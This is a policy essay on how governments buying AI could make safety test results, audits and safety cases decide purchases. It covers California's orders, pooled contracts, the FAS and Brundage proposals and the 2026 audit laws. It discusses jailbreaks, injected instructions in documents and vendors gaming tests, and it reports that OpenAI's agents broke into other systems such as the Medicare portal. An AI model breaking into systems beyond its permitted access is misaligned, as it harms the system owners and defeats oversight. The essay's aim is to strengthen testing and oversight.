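Newsom's office said in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) that the order aimed to make companies meet strong standards. But an attestation is a vendor's own statement, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the FactSheet. A false attestation could expose the company to legal trouble, which may make it more careful. The order does not require test results or set a minimum score. A company could truthfully attest that it has a policy against abusive images while its model still produces them when jailbroken.

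Newsom also asked for recommendations on barring companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a safety score, because officials could rely on the court's judgment. But it would be slow, since a model could cause harm for years before a court ruled on it.

Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) explains that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to reconsider existing contracts. The recommendations were due on 28 July, according to Baker Botts' *California publishes executive order on AI* (2026). The state does not appear to have published them or introduced the certifications. Newsom's September order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites the March order but mentions no results from it. The departments may have delivered their recommendations privately,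 but vendors can't prepare for a certification without seeing its terms.

California has meanwhile been adding AI expertise. In June 2026, the first two advisers from a California Council on Science and Technology programme joined the state's emergency services office and its Department of Technology (CCST, 2026). One of them, Michael Chen, had worked on AI evaluations at METR. Both advisers work on frontier AI risks, incidents and new safety laws. The Department of Technology arranges AI purchases for the rest of the state government, so an adviser there could help officials judge a vendor's evidence if the department asks for that help.

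#### When the state disagrees with Washington

Newsom's order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. Hegseth had designated Anthropic four weeks before the order, so the word "new" may exclude that designation, but the dispute is an obvious example of what Newsom had in mind.

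A second opinion from California could protect a vendor from punishment for refusing a contract term. It also makes a federal exclusion less costly, because the vendor can keep selling to the country's most populous state. If the federal government excluded a company over a dangerous fault, the effect on other public buyers would depend partly on whether California's officer agreed. The officer would need to see the test results to judge that well.

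### Buying together

Pooled contracts let many small buyers share one negotiation. Commonly, one state runs the competition and agrees the terms, and other states and local governments buy on those terms. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* describes a newer example, a statewide agreement that lets departments buy Claude at half price and gives cities and counties the same discount. The department's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* traces the shared contract process for such tools to an earlier order, so the Claude agreement is not evidence that the state has carried out the March order.

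Small buyers have more leverage over a vendor when they buy together. Suppose 600 local governments, about as many public bodies as belong to the GovAI Coalition, each pay a vendor $50,000 a year for an assistant with a fault that would cost $1 million to fix. The vendor wouldn't spend that much to keep one city, even if the city was certain to leave otherwise. If all 600 bought together, the vendor would have $30 million a year at stake, and a 4% chance of losing it would be enough to justify the fix. The coalition's members share forms and contract language but don't buy as a group, and most of the cities in the earlier study planned to adopt only the parts of those materials they liked.

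Even that pool would have limited influence over the largest developers. The fix in the earlier example costs $33 million, slightly more than the pool's $30 million in annual sales, so making the fix would cost more than losing a year's sales, even if that loss was certain. Pools are likely to have more effect on the small companies that sell permit software and government chatbots, which may get most of their income from public customers.

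The people who negotiate a pooled contract must also care about safety. California's technology officials promoted the Claude agreement mainly as a way to save money and spare departments "a lengthy procurement process". That process can waste months, but departments might have used it to ask for a red-team report.

#### One review for everyone

Suppose a central team reviews an AI assistant for ten cities, and any city that knows of a serious fault refuses to buy. The team has a 30% chance of missing such a fault. A city reviewing the assistant alone, with less skill, might have a 90% chance of missing it.

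| | Shared review | Ten separate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given city buys the faulty product | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten cities buy it | 30% | About 35% |
| Average number of cities that buy it | 3 | 9 |

The shared review is clearly better here. But if the cities' own reviews were as good as the central team's, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten missing the fault would fall to less than one in 100,000, while the shared review would still have a 30% chance of missing it and exposing every city at once. Pooling helps most when the members have little expertise and the central reviewers are good. It is dangerous when the members assume that someone competent has checked the product but nobody has.

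The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing can concentrate risk by locking many governments into the same terms. A city that piggybacks on a contract written before jailbreaks were a concern may have no right to test for them. If it finds a fault, it may have no way to tell the other buyers.

California's own assistant, Poppy, shows how a central buyer could respond faster to a bad test result. Poppy gives state employees access to several companies' models through one platform, and became available statewide on 1 July after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees. According to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy*, departments that use it don't have to choose a vendor or run their own security reviews. If one model did badly in a test, the Department of Technology could presumably remove it for everyone and leave the others running, so the vendor would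 lose all its Poppy users at once.

The safeguards the department describes for Poppy mostly concern data, including automatic detection of personal information and a ban on training models with the state's data. Those protections matter, but a department that skips its own review would also need to know how often Poppy gives wrong answers or follows hostile instructions in a document.

Small buyers can do some of this checking with few resources. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose turning broad principles into requirements that a buyer can test before accepting a product. For example, a contract for a case-handling system could require that staff can override every recommendation and that the system records the recommendation and the final decision. An official could check such a requirement in an afternoon.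 The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on real purchases.

The permit office could similarly test its chatbot's accuracy. If a clerk checks the chatbot's answers to 60 typical questions and finds no mistakes, the city can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 answers to such questions is wrong. That test wouldn't reveal whether an attacker could jailbreak the chatbot. The city would still need someone else's red team to check that, and a contract that entitles it to see the results.

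## Proposals to make test results decide purchases

A city can check its chatbot's answers by hand, but it needs outside testers to red-team the chatbot and a contract that entitles it to the results. Federal agencies have better access to testers, but their rules don't specify any test result that would require them to reject a model. Researchers and policy groups have proposed compulsory red-teaming, safety thresholds, company audits and written safety cases to address these problems.

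### Compulsory red-teaming

In July 2024, MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) advised the next US administration to require independent red-teaming of high-risk AI systems, both before an executive agency acquires them and while the agency is using them. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, also wanted agencies to publish the results where appropriate.

Under MITRE's proposal, a benefits agency would have had an outsider's report before it signed a contract, and other agencies might have been able to read it. Agencies would have had to test, but they would not have had to act on the results, and MITRE did not propose a score at which a purchase should stop. The memo also did not address funding.

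MITRE wrote that red-teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas that testers investigated but do not make it safe in general, and that the system needs further testing after updates.

The next administration did not adopt the mandate. OMB told agencies in 2025 to test as far as practicable, and GSA's October clause lets the government run automated assessments but does not require it to.

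### Standard thresholds at the Pentagon

The Federation of American Scientists proposes standard safety thresholds under which the Pentagon would test models before awarding a contract, and vendors would have to take part. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, would do the red-teaming, because it can use classified threat models and knows the missions better than a vendor. Procurement officers would attend workshops on how to use the results.

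A central repository would hold the benchmarks and results, so one programme office could see how a model had performed for another. The Pentagon would also keep testing models after deployment to catch declining performance. Nobody has settled how often it should test them, so the Federation recommends studying this.

Some of the tests would cover people and AI working together. In an air combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, test pilots often overrode an autonomous aircraft too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Checking only whether the software met a threshold would not have revealed this problem.

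The Federation would add $10 million to an existing testing and research budget of the same size, and notes that benchmarking one advanced model can cost millions. If each test cost $2 million, the extra money would pay for tests of five models a year, with nothing left for the new staff and simulators the Federation also proposes. The Pentagon has eight AI vendors in classified settings, and most of them offer several models.

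Another problem is that the Federation would put the red team in the office that chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for the July 2025 awards. Its testers might find it awkward to fail a vendor that their own leaders had just announced. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be more independent, but the Pentagon has cut it in half.

### Audits of the whole company

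Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an independent audit before high-stakes purchases. A government that did so would specify which risks the auditors must cover, what accreditation they need and how much confidence their conclusions must provide. Four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) describe that level of confidence.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
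|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

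At AAL-1, auditors test one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, interview staff and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so a ministry that demanded either would probably have had no eligible vendors.

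They want auditors to examine the whole company because a good result for its best-known product can hide a worse one elsewhere. A developer may give a government customer a version with different guardrails, as xAI planned for national security work. An audit of the public chatbot would reveal little about that version.

One audit of a developer can serve all its customers, so they can share the cost. A $600,000 audit would add 30% to the cost of a $2 million order, and no city would pay that much to vet a $50,000 chatbot. Split among 600 local governments, the audit would cost each of them $1,000. Each would still need to test its own finished product, but that test would cost less than the full audit.

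Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require frontier AI vendors to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a failure has a reason to ask for test results even if the procurement officer doesn't. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary failures in use than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

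Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more business from such rules. The co-authors also describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. *Safety Cases for Procurement of AI* (Nicolai, 2024), a prize-winning project from a course on AI governance, argues that public bodies could ask vendors for safety cases without changing existing procurement frameworks.

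For the benefits agency's assistant, the main claim might be that it will not reveal one claimant's records to another. The vendor could support this with three smaller claims:

- The assistant can open only the file of the claimant whose case is on screen. The evidence would be the access settings and a test of them.
- Instructions hidden in an uploaded document cannot change those settings. The evidence would be a red-team report.
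- Staff catch most replies that contain the wrong person's details. The evidence would be a trial in which they received some faulty drafts.

This helps the official see which results matter. If the access settings hold, an attacker who jailbreaks the assistant still can't reach other claimants' files, so a poor jailbreak score matters less for this claim. If the agency later lets the assistant search every file, the first claim is no longer true and the agency needs a new argument.

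The vendor writes the safety case and may leave out a hazard. An official without technical training could find the case convincing and never notice the omission. An AAL-2 audit would help, because the auditors would check most or all of the safety case. A safety case combined with an audit would suit many buyers better than either alone, although the agency would still have to supply the facts about how its staff work.

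### What a pass mark can promise

Suppose the agency buys the assistant only if it gets through 300 tests without a failure. The tests are independent and imitate ordinary requests. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *q*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^300 = 0.05.

The answer is about 0.00994, very close to the 1% given by the usual shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of tests (3/300). The agency can therefore be about 95% confident that the assistant fails in fewer than 1% of similar requests. If staff make 10,000 such requests a day, the assistant could still fail up to 100 times a day. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound would fall to about ten failures a day.

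The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, so an agency that sets a strict pass mark can reject a good product. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 tests. The agency could allow retests but would have to limit the number of attempts. An assistant that fails once in 100 requests has only a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the vendor can make ten attempts, each with fresh tests, and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The agency should therefore ask in its solicitation for every result, including those from auditors the vendor no longer uses.

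#### Why attackers break the calculation

The bound assumes that future requests resemble the tests, but attackers can search for the rare prompts that work and then use them repeatedly.

Suppose one attack prompt in 10,000 gets the assistant to leak a record. A tester who tries 300 prompts at random has about a 3% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker whose software tries 10,000 has about a 63% chance. A working prompt may then succeed almost every time, and other people can copy it, so the 1% bound is no guide to how often the assistant will fail once one is found.

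Red-teamers try to imitate this kind of search. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, explains that red-teaming tries to go beyond model benchmarks by imitating real attacks on the whole system. It acknowledges many open questions about how to do this and healthy scepticism about how well it works. A pass mark for attacks should therefore state the effort behind it. For example, it could require that an assistant leak no records when five skilled testers with full access attack it for two weeks. CAISI chose the strongest of 31 attacks before measuring its success rate, which is also closer to what an attacker would do than using a random sample.

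#### Why an update voids the result

The bound applies only to the version and configuration the testers examined. An updated assistant may be safer, but the old calculation does not bound its failure rate.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An agency that sets a pass mark could apply this by repeating the tests, with new prompts, before accepting an update. Automated tests make this practical for ordinary requests. Two weeks of skilled attacks are much harder to repeat every month, so the agency might reserve them for a new model or new powers, such as permission to send emails.

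### The White House accord and the state audit laws

Three government initiatives in 2026 could give buyers more independent evidence, but none has a known link to purchasing.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets an audit | Six companies that volunteered | Large frontier developers | Developers that choose to |
| What auditors examine | Whether internal controls work | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | An AI system's risks, or controls needed to comply with state law |
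| Main date for audits | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Duty begins on 1 January 2028 | State sets criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| Link to purchasing | None known | None known | None |

#### A voluntary promise

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The controls should monitor dangerous capabilities and stop models from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer.

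The companies can choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so a buyer may struggle to compare the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

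On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire an auditor by the end of the year and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, did not tie any contract to these dates.

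Government buyers could provide some of the missing enforcement. All six companies already deal with the Pentagon or GSA, and an agency could ask for the auditor's report in its next solicitation. The companies might then choose lenient auditors, unless the agency also set standards for the audit.

#### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required developers to publish safety information, but not to have auditors check it. The Illinois law applies to large frontier developers, which must exceed a $500 million threshold, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026).

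The auditors will determine whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. A developer with modest protocols could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious protocols. The law includes rules on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which should give buyers some useful information. But the duties in LegiScan's summary fall on developers, and a bad audit would not by itself stop a state agency from buying.

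California took a softer approach in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the state does not endorse any AI system. Companies may pay the organisations that assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

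An earlier version of SB 813 would have tied the law more closely to purchasing by setting up a commission with formal links to state agencies "deploying or procuring" AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law contains no such commission and does not mention the vendor certifications that Newsom had requested in March. California could still connect the law to those certifications by accepting a designated organisation's report as evidence, so that a certification would rest on more than the vendor's own statement.

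### Gaming, scarce auditors and waivers

Any test that decides a sale gives vendors a reason to train for it. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the prompts private and having companies promise not to view, store or train on them. Auditors could also plant marked entries that would later reveal whether a model had learned from the test. A stronger protection is to run the test in a sealed computing environment, where the developer can't see the prompts and the auditor can't copy the model. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

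For now, buyers would depend heavily on the developer's promise. They could make cheating less tempting by publishing the threshold and the kinds of attack but drawing new prompts for each test. Vendors would know what they had to achieve but would find it harder to memorise the answers.

The supply of auditors may be a tighter limit. The accord's six signatories need auditors within weeks, and the Illinois duty will add demand in 2028. If governments also required audits before high-stakes purchases, unqualified firms could enter the market and charge less than careful ones. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by an auditor, calls for rules under the accord partly so that auditors who do the work properly are not undercut.

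Brundage and colleagues accept that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. They propose accreditation, training for academic researchers and a body that inspects the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. They worry that small auditors will avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so they suggest carefully limited legal protection for audits done in good faith. A government could start with a few defence and health purchases while the supply of auditors grows, but most purchases would then remain uncovered.

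Waivers can weaken even a well-designed requirement. Under the Orange Book, a vendor that expected a waiver had little reason to wait for a rating. Suppose fixing a fault costs $33 million. If failing the test would certainly lose the sale, a contract worth more than $33 million would justify the fix. If officials waive the requirement for half the vendors that fail, the contract has to be worth more than $66 million, because failing then carries only a 50% chance of losing the sale.

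Officials still need a way to buy an imperfect system in an emergency. A waiver approved by a named senior official would allow this, and having it expire after a few months would leave the vendor with a reason to fix the fault. The vendor should also have to agree to the missing tests before it gets the contract.

### Competition, speed and politics

Some companies won't pay for an audit or let outsiders see their internal records, so a strict requirement could leave agencies with fewer bidders. Open-weight models are a particular problem because an agency may buy one from a reseller with no power over its developer. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies had already objected that GSA's revised draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

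The Federation of American Scientists replies that open models may be easier to test, because testers can see more of how they work. It recommends the same evaluation criteria for open and closed models. This is a good answer for thresholds but a weaker one for company audits, because access to a model's weights does not show whether its developer hid an incident. An agency could accept stronger tests of the finished product instead of a company audit, at least for uses where the developer's conduct matters less.

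Tests also take time. An AAL-2 audit takes months, longer than some British defence purchases are now supposed to take. The Federation argues that benchmarking can make fast purchases more reliable and avoid costly contract changes later. This argument is persuasive if the test is ready before the agency starts to buy. A yearly audit of the developer would not delay each new contract, and a shared repository could save a second agency from repeating the first agency's work. The final test of a particular assistant with its own tools and data would still cause some delay.

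The definition of safety can also become political. Companies that commented on GSA's revised draft objected to the Unbiased AI Principles too. A vendor may reasonably fear that officials who can set a threshold for leaked records will also set one for opinions they dislike.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free from political influence, and an oversight body with several sources of funding and members from outside the AI and auditing industries. But they would give the government final approval of that body's standards, so officials could still influence the definition of harm. An agency can make abuse harder by specifying a harm that people with different politics would recognise, such as the share of attacks that make an assistant send private records to a stranger.

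### What purchasing rules can't reach

Even a perfectly designed pass mark would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that purchasing rules alone, however strict, probably can't address every risk from frontier AI. Some developers don't sell to government agencies. Others, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritise releasing products to outside customers, so they have no government sales to lose.

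Harm can also occur before a model is on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal while doing internal research, and testing ChatGPT before buying it would not have prevented that. Thieves could also steal a model's weights during development and use them without the filters that paying customers get.

A company-wide audit would let buyers influence more than the product they are buying, because auditors would also look at internal use, information security and how the company handles incidents. For example, the Pentagon could refuse to buy ChatGPT until OpenAI showed that its research agents could not get onto the open internet. But this would require buyers to care about risks to other people, and OpenAI could still give up the contract and continue the research.

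Regulation covers a developer whether or not it has government customers. Illinois, for example, will require audits from large frontier developers. A legislature can also penalise dangerous conduct that happens before a sale. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe procurement as a middle ground between doing nothing and imposing a mandate on the whole industry. They see wider audit requirements above a certain threshold as the more comprehensive option.

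A mandate would still need a standard for the auditors to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require developers to have safety policies but contain few rules about how good those policies must be. An agency buying an assistant for benefit claims can set much more specific requirements, because the agency knows who will use the assistant, which records the assistant can open and how a mistake would harm a claimant.
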